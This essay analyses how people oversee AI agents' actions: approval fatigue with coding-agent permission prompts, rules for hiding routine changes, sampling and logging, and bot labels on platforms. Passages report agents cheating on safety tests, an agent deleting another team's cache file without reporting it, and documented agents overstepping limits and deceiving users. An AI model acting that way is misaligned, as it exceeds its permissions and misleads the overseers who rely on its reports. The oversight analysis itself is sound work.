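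Boredom may also explain much of why people miss rare targets. In Dewis, Hout and colleagues' *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the two rates. The experiment relied on self-reports and did not test base rates as low as 1%. If the result holds, long sessions and low base rates harm review partly in the same way, and breaks may help with both.

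### Alarms that are usually false

Hospital monitors are supposed to sound an alarm when something looks wrong so that nurses don't have to watch every heartbeat. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive-care units for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Brushing teeth can trigger a false alarm, and when specially trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms, they found that 88.8% were false.

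Even a true alarm may require no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Alarm fatigue* occurs when staff hear so many false or irrelevant alarms that they stop responding. In 2010 a monitored patient died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but they lack good evidence on how strong the link is and disagree on how to measure fatigue. The deaths show that the danger is real, but nobody knows how many alarms a day are too many.

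Security analysts face even worse odds. The survey of security teams cites measurements from one large operation where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack, so an analyst there could dismiss every alert unread and almost always be right.

### What users do with approval prompts

Coding agents can put their users in a similar position to those nurses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", which is close to South's consent fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

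A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if 99% of an agent's commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which is more informative. Some of those users surely rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

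Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

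Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be at work. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session. Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to explain easily. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

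Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, a 2026 study by Anthropic found that new users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in. The study's text, published in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of the change may come from users changing the default of manual approval to suit their preferences, rather than from greater trust in the agent.

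Users who get too many prompts also build their own filters, often carelessly, so showing every action by default doesn't ensure that anyone sees them all. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed altogether.

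In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for individual and team plans. Software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automatic check. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

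### How far the comparison holds

The shortage of time needs no analogy, because He and colleagues measured it in code that AI had largely written.

The vigilance decrement is a weaker guide here. Mackworth's subjects had to catch brief jumps of a clock hand, whereas a log entry stays where it is. Klein and Feltmate recount that the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when the signal remains in view. Someone watching an agent click through a website is in much the same position as the radar operator, unlike someone reading yesterday's changes. Permission prompts also wait for an answer, yet Anthropic's testers still did worse after many of them. Habit or hurry may explain that better than declining vigilance does.

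The low-prevalence effect probably carries over to both log review and live monitoring. Mammograms, like log entries, stay in view until the reader moves on. For live monitoring, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) found that people watching items that changed gradually and continuously were slower to spot rare targets and missed more of them. But these experiments use targets that a person can recognize on sight, such as a letter, a weapon or a tumor. The finance agent's bad merge looks exactly like a good one, so the reviewer has to look something up to discover that the bank account belongs to the wrong firm. Reviewers of agents' actions could therefore do worse than the laboratory figures suggest.

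Other differences favor the reviewer. She can sort the list, search it, compare a record with its earlier version or ask a colleague, and she can undo many bad changes once she finds them. The mammogram study doesn't show that reviewers miss 30% of agents' harmful actions. Nobody can work out that figure without knowing how often agents' everyday actions do harm, and none of these studies measures that base rate.

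Alarms resemble permission prompts more than lists of changes. An alarm interrupts a nurse to report that something may be wrong, and a prompt interrupts a developer to ask for a decision. People learn to dismiss alarms and prompts that are nearly always unnecessary. There is a similar worry about how people react to repeated disclosure notices. A list of changes doesn't interrupt anyone, so readers are more likely to skim it or stop opening it.

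### More reviewers, or fewer actions

An operator with too many actions to review could hire more reviewers or make the agent do less, without hiding anything. The company that He and colleagues studied chose to triple its pull requests without tripling its reviewers. If an operator instead hides the actions it can't review, it keeps the gain in output, while others may be harmed by what nobody checked. This is a serious objection to hiding actions, because overload is often the operator's own choice. Wikipedia limits the speed of its bots, and a company could limit its agents too.

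More reviewers would help with time, and shorter shifts would help with attention, but harmful changes would be just as rare. If ten people divide the finance agent's 10,000 changes, each reads 1,000 and can expect to find one harmful change among them, which is the same 0.1% base rate that a single reviewer faced.

Having two people read the same change could help, though it takes twice the work. If each misses 30% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. But two people who both expect to find nothing may well miss the same ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study finding that a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect and another finding that it does not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cancers among the images to keep readers alert did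 not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

Becker and colleagues got better results from planted targets. They scattered 50 displays with a known target among 250 ordinary ones and told people afterwards where the target had been. People then found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms, but the improvement was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. If a company plants fake duplicate suppliers, its reviewers might catch more bad merges without getting better at catching an agent that emails a contract to the wrong client.

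Reducing the number of decisions is more promising, but it is often a kind of filtering. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors announce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, only when it starts and stops. This reduces alarms because the monitor no longer repeats what the nurse already knows. Asking a developer to approve one plan instead of fifty commands works similarly. The developer is more likely to read the plan, but won't see every step that follows from it.

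Hiding routine actions can also raise the base rate of harm among those that remain. Suppose a filter hides 9,000 of the 10,000 changes, including one of the ten harmful ones. The reviewer now has 1,000 changes to read, nine of them harmful, so the base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. That may not make her much better at noticing harmful changes, because they are still rare and few of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined tested base rates below 1%. The extra time is more likely to help, since she can spend ten times as long on each change and look up the bank account. But she no longer sees one of the harmful changes, so someone has to look for it in another way, for example by checking a sample of what the filter hides.

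The objection is therefore right about actions that can't be undone. A company that cannot afford to have someone check every change of bank details should not let an agent make them. The objection is much less persuasive about repaired links and corrected dates, where a second or third reviewer would spend whole days confirming that nothing is wrong. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of what people no longer read.

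## Choosing which actions to hide and checking the hidden ones

A company that lets some changes through unread needs a rule for picking them and a way to notice when the rule stops working. Suppose the company with the two suppliers now runs twenty-five agents like its first one. Together they make 10,000 changes a day, 20 of them harmful. Its reviewers can read 500 changes a day, which takes a little over four hours at thirty seconds each. We assume they recognize 90% of the harmful changes they read, an optimistic assumption because people often miss rare targets.

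If the reviewers pick their 500 changes at random, they read 5% of the total and, on average, one of the 20 harmful changes. At a 90% hit rate, they catch an average of 0.9 harmful changes a day.

Suppose the company then uses a rule to hide 9,000 changes as routine, and the rule mistakenly hides 4 of the harmful ones. The other 16 are in the remaining 1,000, of which the reviewers read half. On average, they see 8 harmful changes and catch 7.2, eight times as many as before for the same work.

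All of that gain depends on how well the rule separates harmful changes from harmless ones. If the company hid 9,000 changes at random, it would hide about 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewers would see one of the remaining two and catch 0.9 on average, the same as if the company had hidden nothing.

With the good rule, 12.8 harmful changes a day still get past the reviewers. The filter hides only 4 of these. Another 8 are visible but go unread, and the reviewers read and misjudge the remaining 0.8. A rule that hid no harmful changes would raise the number caught to 9 a day, while doubling the number of reviews would raise it to 14.4. In this example, the company would gain more from extra reviewers than from a better filter.

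### Four rules for calling an action routine

The simplest rule hides actions based on which account took them, as Wikipedia's bot flag mostly does. It is easy to apply because the log already records the account, and it suits a program that does one thing. But it also hides every mistake the trusted account makes, along with anything the account does outside its approved task. The finance agent that merged the two suppliers had permission to merge suppliers, so this rule would hide the bad merge.

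A rule by type of action is based on the change itself rather than the account. The company could hide repaired links and corrected dates but show every merge. This rule would also hide a harmful action of a usually harmless type, such as a corrected date that moves a payment deadline. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers' tools reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Clearing a cache normally involves deleting files, so a rule by type would probably have hidden the deletion.

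The rule also can't distinguish between actions that have the same label in the log. If "supplier record updated" covers both a new telephone number and a new bank account, the company has to hide both or show both.

A third rule goes by how much harm an action could do and whether someone can reverse it. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging transactions above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power and the running of many sub-agents, which are agents that another agent has started. The operator could then pause a flagged action to confirm that the user approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. This rule misses small losses, and large ones that software can't recognize in advance. The bad merge looks minor and reversible because restoring the old bank account number takes a second, but the payment that followed was costly and irreversible. People can easily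 reverse a change only until something else relies on it, so the company should treat as irreversible any change to a field that its payment software reads.

The fourth rule uses a model trained on past decisions to estimate how likely reviewers are to reject an action, and people look at the actions that score at or above a threshold. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) tests this on a question-and-answer site where programmers propose edits to each other's posts. Reviewers see the high-scoring edits first. The rest stay in the ordinary queue, or the site may accept them automatically after a waiting period if the risk is tolerable. A higher threshold saves work but leaves more bad edits unprioritized. A better model reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it.

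A score can combine many clues that the simpler rules use one at a time. But it misses kinds of harm missing from the training data, because a new kind of mistake may not resemble anything reviewers have rejected. It also repeats reviewers' past oversights. If the company's reviewers approved bad merges for a year, a model trained on their decisions will give bad merges a low score.

| Rule | What the company might hide | What passes unseen |
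|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Everything from an approved agent | The agent's mistakes, and anything done with its stolen login |
| Type of action | Repaired links and corrected dates | The corrected date that moves a payment deadline |
| Cost and reversibility | Cheap changes that someone can undo | Small losses that add up, and changes that other software relies on before anyone undoes them |
| Risk score | Everything below the threshold | New kinds of harm, and kinds that past reviewers missed |

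The company can combine the rules and hide a change only if it passes all four. This leaves more changes to read but makes a harmful one less likely to be hidden. Several rules can still miss the same harmful change. The bad merge came from an approved agent, belonged to an approved type and probably had a low score, so only a cost rule that covers payment fields would have kept it visible.

### How a good rule goes bad

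All four rules depend on agents behaving as they did when the rules were written. But an agent's behavior can *drift*, or change over time, when its operator rewrites its instructions, gives it new tools or data, or replaces the AI model that runs it. The account name and the filter stay the same through these changes.

Replacing the model can greatly change how often an agent cheats. The cache test is part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of AI models' results on safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, nearly eighty times the lowest rate.

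These rates count test runs that included cheating, so they don't measure the share of everyday changes that do harm. They are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the rates differ far too much between models for imprecision alone to explain, so "done by an agent" is a poor definition of routine. Even two models from the same developer can differ widely, as Google's do. An operator who switches an agent to a cheaper model should treat it as a new agent and review its work again before hiding it, much as Wikipedia usually requires a new request for a new bot task.

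A compromised account is a more serious case of the same problem. If the company hides changes based on who made them, a thief who steals the finance agent's login can make changes that are hidden too. Rules based on the type and cost of an action work better, because a thief who wants money eventually has to change a payment field. Someone with legitimate control of a label can also deliberately misuse it to hide harmful actions.

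Small actions can add up to a large change without any of them breaking a rule. If an agent raises a customer's credit limit by 1% a day, each change is easy to reverse, yet the limit doubles in seventy days. Several agents can also produce this effect together. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents moving money or data quickly between organizations, which may be harmless when one agent does it but can overload a system when a vast number do.

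The remedy is to apply the threshold to a running total. Chan and colleagues point to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume so it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. The company could likewise total the changes to each credit limit over three months, whichever agents made them, and show reviewers the whole series once the total passes 10%. An agent that moves slowly enough could still stay under the threshold, so the period needs to be long enough to catch the slowest change that would be worrying.

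A filter can also hide actions that its rule doesn't cover. On Wikipedia's watchlist, for example, hiding a bot edit can hide a human edit as well.

### What scores have done on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has long used software to find bad edits. One program, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to recognize vandalism and reverts the clear cases without waiting for a person. It went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, and *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the outages as natural experiments. Edits took almost twice as long to revert while ClueBot NG was down. People and other programs reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages, but they reverted the remaining bad edits later.

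On this evidence, the bot mainly saved time, because others eventually did the same work. The company's records are private, so fewer people could do that work in a bot's place.

A later tool, RCFilters, marks suspicious edits and leaves people to decide whether to revert them. It colors entries in the list of recent changes according to a score from ORES, a machine-learning service that predicts whether an edit is damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied RCFilters on 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. It compared edits that scored just above a cutoff between colors, which get a flag, with edits that scored just below, which do not. Because the cutoffs are arbitrary, the two groups are practically alike. If reviewers revert the flagged edits much more often, the flag is the likely cause.

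| Flag | Estimated share reverted just below the cutoff | Estimated share reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | about 5.6% | about 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | about 25% | about 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | about 73% | about 80% |

An edit just below the lowest cutoff was thus about a third as likely to be reverted as a nearly identical one just above it. RCFilters still listed the lower-scoring edits, but without a color. A filter that hid them would presumably widen the gap. The third row is the least reliable, because on some wikis bots automatically revert edits above that cutoff.

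The flags might also have led reviewers to revert good edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked how often a third editor undid the revert. For edits by people without an account, the rate fell slightly at the two higher cutoffs, from about 3.1% to 2.8% and from 3.3% to 2.9%. It did not detectably change for edits by registered editors without a user page. These results are only weakly reassuring, because most bad reverts may never attract a third editor, but they show no sign that reviewers were following the flags blindly.

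The study also has evidence that reviewers judged edits partly by who made them. Near the lowest cutoff, they reverted 13.5% of unflagged edits by unregistered editors and 4.6% of those by registered editors. For flagged edits, the rates were 19.2% and 14.3%, so the gap was roughly half as large. At the next cutoff, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. Reviewers had apparently been giving registered editors the benefit of the doubt, and the flags prompted them to check more closely.

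A second comparison went the other way, which weakens the argument for scores over reputation. Among registered editors near the lowest cutoff, the flag raised the share of edits reverted from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a user page, a common sign of a newcomer, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. ORES is also biased against unregistered editors and editors without user pages. A score can reduce unfair suspicion of outsiders, but an operator shouldn't count on it. The study also excluded edits by bots, so it cannot show whether a flag would make reviewers look harder at an agent they had learned to ignore.

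More recently, Wikimedia has built Automoderator, which automatically reverts edits with a high enough risk score. Developers estimated in a task on Wikimedia Phabricator that about 1% of its reverts would be mistakes at a proposed threshold. Such caution limits how many edits it can revert. On Turkish Wikipedia, with the threshold at 0.99, Automoderator handled less than 1% of all reverts, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Despite this caution, Ukrainian Wikipedia turned it off after reviewing its false positives. In November 2025, the developers announced on Wikimedia Phabricator that they were offering wikis a second model, which they expected to revert more edits with fewer mistakes.

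A lower threshold finds more damage but also flags more good edits. An analysis of about 3.4 million edits to German Wikipedia, also on Wikimedia Phabricator, found that a threshold of 0.56 would flag 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted, which could mean up to 500,000 needless flags in thirteen months. Volunteers might accept that many colored entries in a list, but no wiki would tolerate wrongful reverts on that scale. The company likewise needs separate thresholds for blocking a change and for showing it to a reviewer, even if both use the same score.

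### Sampling the hidden changes

People who check only what software flags don't find out what it missed. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search old records of agents' test runs for cheating. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST acknowledges that the software may have missed others. The company has to look at some of the changes its filter hides to find out what the filter misses.

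Sampling the hidden changes takes reviews away from the visible ones, where harm is more common. Of the 1,000 visible changes, 1.6% are harmful, compared with about 0.04% of the 9,000 hidden ones, so reviewing a visible change is 36 times more likely to find harm. If the company moves 100 of its 500 daily reviews to the hidden set, the 400 visible changes still reviewed include 6.4 harmful ones, and reviewers catch about 5.76 of them. The 100 hidden reviews add 0.04. The number of harmful changes caught each day falls from 7.2 to about 5.8, so sampling is a bad way to catch rare harm.

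Sampling is worth doing because it can warn of a large rise in harmful changes. Suppose a new model is introduced and 5% of the hidden changes, or 450 a day, are now harmful. Each change in a random sample then has a 95% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 100 are harmless is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The sample therefore has about a 99.4% chance of containing at least one harmful change, compared with about 4% at the original rate of 4 in 9,000.

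The same reasoning shows how large a sample has to be. Let p be the share of hidden changes that are harmful and n the number sampled. The chance that the sample contains no harmful change is (1 − p)^n. To contain at least one with confidence c, the sample must satisfy

(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − c), and so

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

The result is rounded up to a whole number. Auditors call this discovery sampling, because its purpose is to discover whether a problem exists, and they need further work to measure it. For 95% confidence, the formula gives these sizes:

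| Share of hidden changes that are harmful | Harmful changes hidden per day | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 59 |
| 1% | 90 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 2,995 |

A sample of about 60 would be enough to warn of the 5% failure, and the company would lose 0.8 catches a day, compared with 1.4 for a sample of 100. Reviewers may also fail to recognize some of the harm they see. If they recognize 90% of it, p in the formula becomes 0.9p, and the first sample grows from 59 to 66.

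The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the whole. To be 95% confident of finding at least one of the original 4 harmful changes, reviewers would have to read about 4,700 of the 9,000, more than nine times what they can read in a day.

If reviewers find nothing wrong in a sample of 100 hidden changes, they can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 3%, which could still mean up to about 265 harmful changes a day. After 30 days of clean samples, or 3,000 reviewed changes, that limit falls to about 0.1%. But if the rate had risen to 0.1% at the start of the month, about 270 harmful changes would have gone through by the end of it.

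The company should also decide beforehand what to do when a sample contains harm. At the original rate, a harmful change will turn up by chance about once every three or four weeks, so a single find justifies only a closer look. Two finds on the same day would happen on about one day in a thousand at the original rate, but on 96% of days if 5% of hidden changes had become harmful. After two finds in a day, the company should put the affected class back in the default view until someone finds the cause.

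Software should draw the sample at random from everything the filter hid, because sampling doesn't work if reviewers pick the changes they find easiest to check. Even a random sample can miss errors in a small class. If the 9,000 hidden changes include only 100 merges, a sample of 100 changes will contain about one merge on average and none on about one day in three. On those days, reviewers would find no bad merges even if every merge were wrong. Drawing ten merges separately each day, which auditors call stratified sampling, would fix this. It is worth the extra work for any class where mistakes do more harm than usual.

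Sampling is very unlikely to catch a single harmful change. If a thief uses the agent's account to make one change, the sample of 100 has a 1.1% chance of including it. The company should therefore not hide any class in which one bad change would be a disaster, however rare bad changes have been.

Reviewers can supplement the random sample with changes they already suspect were mislabeled. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) describes a tool for checking the scores that ORES gave to 35.6 million human edits on English Wikipedia in 2019. The tool collects edits that ORES predicted to be harmless but someone reverted, which are likely misses, and edits that ORES predicted to be damaging but nobody reverted within a year, which are likely false alarms. People then inspect and label these edits, and they find the model's errors much more efficiently than they would in a random sample.

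The company could do the same with hidden changes that a colleague later undid or a supplier complained about. This can't replace the random sample, because it would miss any harm that nobody has noticed, such as the wrong bank account.

### What the log must hold

For each hidden change, the log must record details such as the old and new values and who authorized it. It must also record which rule hid the change, its score, the threshold at the time, and whether anyone looked at it later.

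TeBlunthuis and colleagues could do their study only because such records existed. Developers kept changing ORES, so a score calculated in 2020 might differ from the one a reviewer had seen in 2019. The researchers took the original scores from a Wikimedia Foundation log and worked out the threshold for each edit from old configurations and the server log. If the company saves only the current version of its filter, it won't be able to explain in March why the filter hid a change in January.

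The log must also come from a source other than the agent's own account of its work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI testing organization METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its limits and was deceptive about it. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging for people who keep and read logs, although a public collection can include only incidents that somebody discovered.

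Chan and colleagues recommend that both the operator and the service on which an agent acts keep logs. The operator's log can show what the agent received, which tools it called and how it used its memory, while the service's log shows the effect. They also describe cheaper logs that record only summaries, samples or actions above a certain importance. These would suit many purposes but are risky for hidden changes. If a log leaves out actions because they seem unimportant, it uses the same criterion as the filter, and nobody can check whether those actions should have been hidden.

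How long to keep the log depends on how slowly harm appears. The credit limit that rises by 1% a day takes seventy days to double, so a thirty-day log would never show the whole rise. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to outlast the agent, because its effects can come late or because a user may start a second agent that continues the first one's work. But an agent's log may reveal a lot about the person it works for, so Chan and colleagues suggest limiting who can see which records and in how much detail. The company could let reviewers see the changes and release the names attached to them only for an investigation.

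Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and operators to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points to the related duties to report on a system's performance once it is in use (Article 72) and to document serious incidents (Article 73). It argues that such information is most useful when governments can connect incidents with records of how people used the system.

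Under the Act's original text, the logging duties start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so operators can't rely on the original date. The date makes no difference for many everyday agents. An agent that tidies supplier records, for example, probably does not count as high-risk, so these articles would not require the company to keep any record of the bad merge.

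## Bot labels on social networks and code-hosting sites

Wikipedia's volunteers check a bot before the site hides its edits. Most social networks ask operators to label their bots but don't check them. They show the bots' posts by default, so the label rarely hides anything harmful. The bigger problem on these sites is unlabeled automated accounts that pass for people.

### What five platforms require

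According to X's *About automated account labels*, the person who manages a bot on X turns on its label, and doing so also links the bot to that person's own account. The label appears under the name on the bot's profile and "may" also appear on its posts, so a reader who sees a single post might have to open the profile to learn that software wrote it.

X's developer rules require the label on every bot that uses the X API, the interface through which programs read and post, and the bot's bio must also name whoever runs it. The help page also mentions the requirement, though it refers to accounts that accept an invitation to a test group as well. X's list of profile labels still describes the label as "currently in testing", so a developer who read only that list could reasonably think it was optional.

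The developer rules also limit what a labeled bot may do. It may reply only to users who engaged with it first, and it may never like a post. Developers need X's approval before they launch AI-generated replies, but other bots can apparently start posting without X's review. X can audit a developer's compliance up to once a year.

X also has a kind of bot account whose label depends less on the operator's honesty. A developer creates the account through the API, and it has no password or login, so only a program with the account's token can post from it. X labels these accounts "Automated by @owner", where @owner is the account that owns the app. This label is about as reliable as an account label gets, but it covers only bots whose developers chose to create them this way.

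Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, relies on account holders to label their own bots by ticking a box marked "This is an automated account". Nobody has to approve the label. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* calls this polite for an account that no human monitors. X's definition instead covers accounts that perform programmed actions through the API. A weather bot whose owner reads every reply would therefore need a label on X but arguably not on Mastodon. Laws on bot disclosure have their own definitions.

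Bluesky account holders can mark themselves as automated, and other people can label them too. A *labeler* is a service that attaches labels to accounts and posts it doesn't own. AT Protocol's *Labels*, which describes the system Bluesky runs on, defines a label mainly as a source, a subject and a short value such as "spam". Account holders store labels about themselves in their own records. A label from someone else is a separate object with its own authentication, so software can check who issued it.

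Turner's *How to use Bluesky Labellers* explains that readers who subscribe to a labeler can hide all posts with a certain label, or everything from accounts that have it. The labeler chooses the default setting for new subscribers. Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, as it stood in 2024, distinguishes between a label on an account, which affects everything the account posts, and a label on a profile, which never hides content. A bot mark that operators put in their own profile would fall under the second rule, so it would inform readers without letting them filter out the bot's posts. Anyone who wanted to hide bots would need a labeler that looks for them.

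On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a new label for automated accounts in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Developers register these accounts and receive an "[App]" label. Reddit had already labeled content from apps built on its own developer platform, and it began labeling account profiles on March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

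Social Media Today reports that Huffman told users the label means they are dealing with "a machine, not a person". It also means the bot is allowed to be there, because Reddit labels only accounts that follow its rules and removes the other bots it finds. A spam bot that Reddit hasn't found yet has no label, so it looks like any other user.

The chat service Discord puts an "APP" tag beside the name of every account that a developer has registered as an app. The tag comes with the account type, so the developer can't switch it off. Discord forbids people to automate ordinary accounts. It calls its separate communities servers, and whoever manages a server decides whether to let an app in. Discord also verifies apps before they can join more than 100 servers.

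| Platform | Who applies the label? | Does anyone check? | Who sees it? | Can a reader filter by it? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | The operator, or X for bots created through the API | X approves AI replies and may audit developers | Visitors to the profile, and sometimes readers of a post | Only by blocking or muting accounts one by one | Posts shown |
| Mastodon | The account holder | Nobody beforehand | Visitors to the profile | Only by blocking or muting accounts one by one | Posts shown |
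| Bluesky | The account holder or a labeler | Each labeler sets its own standard | Everyone for the holder's own mark, subscribers for a labeler's | Yes, for a labeler's labels | Posts shown until the reader subscribes, then the labeler's setting |
| Reddit | Reddit, after the developer registers | Reddit | Anyone who sees the labeled name or profile | Only by blocking accounts one by one | Posts shown |
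| Discord | Discord, for every registered app | Discord, for apps in many servers | Anyone who sees a message from the app | Only by blocking apps one by one | Messages shown |

Since these sites show labeled posts by default, a labeled bot's mistakes stay visible, unlike the bot edits missing from Wikipedia's list of changes. But Wikipedia gives operators more reason to label their bots. The bot right lets them edit faster, and the flag stops other editors from complaining about flooded lists. A Mastodon operator gets only a reputation for good manners, and one who wants the account to be taken for a person's has a reason to leave the box unchecked.

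### Operators who think the rule is for someone else

Some operators leave the label off, or ignore other rules about bots, without meaning to deceive anyone. Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run chat network used largely by open-source software projects, forbids bots to join a channel without permission from the people who run that channel. Its staff also have to assume that an agent built on a large language model (LLM) may at any moment do anything its software allows. Together these rules exclude agents that can move between channels on their own.

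People kept connecting such agents anyway, including some built with the agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that several of the agents' administrators had written emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't cover their software, so staff couldn't attribute the connections simply to ignorance of the rules.

Participants at the meeting decided against naming the offending programs in the policy, because staff believe that agents and their operators tend to conclude they are exempt if they don't find themselves on a list of examples. A longer list could therefore lead to more of the same mistake. The participants chose to clarify the network's FAQ first and to return to the policy in January 2027.

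Attendees also discussed whether to require "bot mode", a setting Libera.Chat expects to introduce that tags every message a program sends while it is on. They quickly leaned toward requiring it for bots that send LLM-generated messages, for transparency. They found it harder to decide whether to require it for all bots. Some preferred a strong recommendation, others objected that nobody can enforce a recommendation, and nobody much liked a requirement that staff would knowingly leave unenforced. They postponed that decision too.

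Bot mode would not have solved the problem that started the discussion, because an operator who believes the bot policy doesn't apply to an AI agent will probably believe the same about the bot tag. A ban on the software works on these operators if staff can recognize the software, since it doesn't depend on operators classifying themselves correctly.

### Labels on code

Code hosting offers the clearest cases of labels on single actions, since programmers already attach a name and a message to each saved change, or *commit*. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, also labels some accounts. It adds "[bot]" to the end of an app's account name and shows a badge next to it. One example is "dependabot[bot]", which proposes updates to outdated components. Operators can also set aside an ordinary user account for a program, but GitHub doesn't put a badge on those accounts. GitHub's list of proposed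 changes, called *pull requests*, includes those from bots by default, though a reader can exclude a particular app by name in a search.

Coding agents act on GitHub either under their own names or through a programmer's login. GitHub's own Copilot agent opens pull requests under its own name and credits the person who assigned the task. An agent on a programmer's own computer usually works through the programmer's login, so GitHub attributes the pull request to the programmer. Some of these tools disclose the agent in a line of the commit message. Claude Code, for example, has by default named Claude as a co-author. The programmer can delete this line, and some have a motive to do so because maintainers tend to accept fewer pull requests from bots.

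The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried to make such a line a rule and gave up within the year. At a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy on AI. The outcome was that a person must be responsible for every patch (a proposed change) and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rule arrived with Linux 7.0. A patch made with AI help was to carry a line beginning "Assisted-by", followed by the agent's name and model version.

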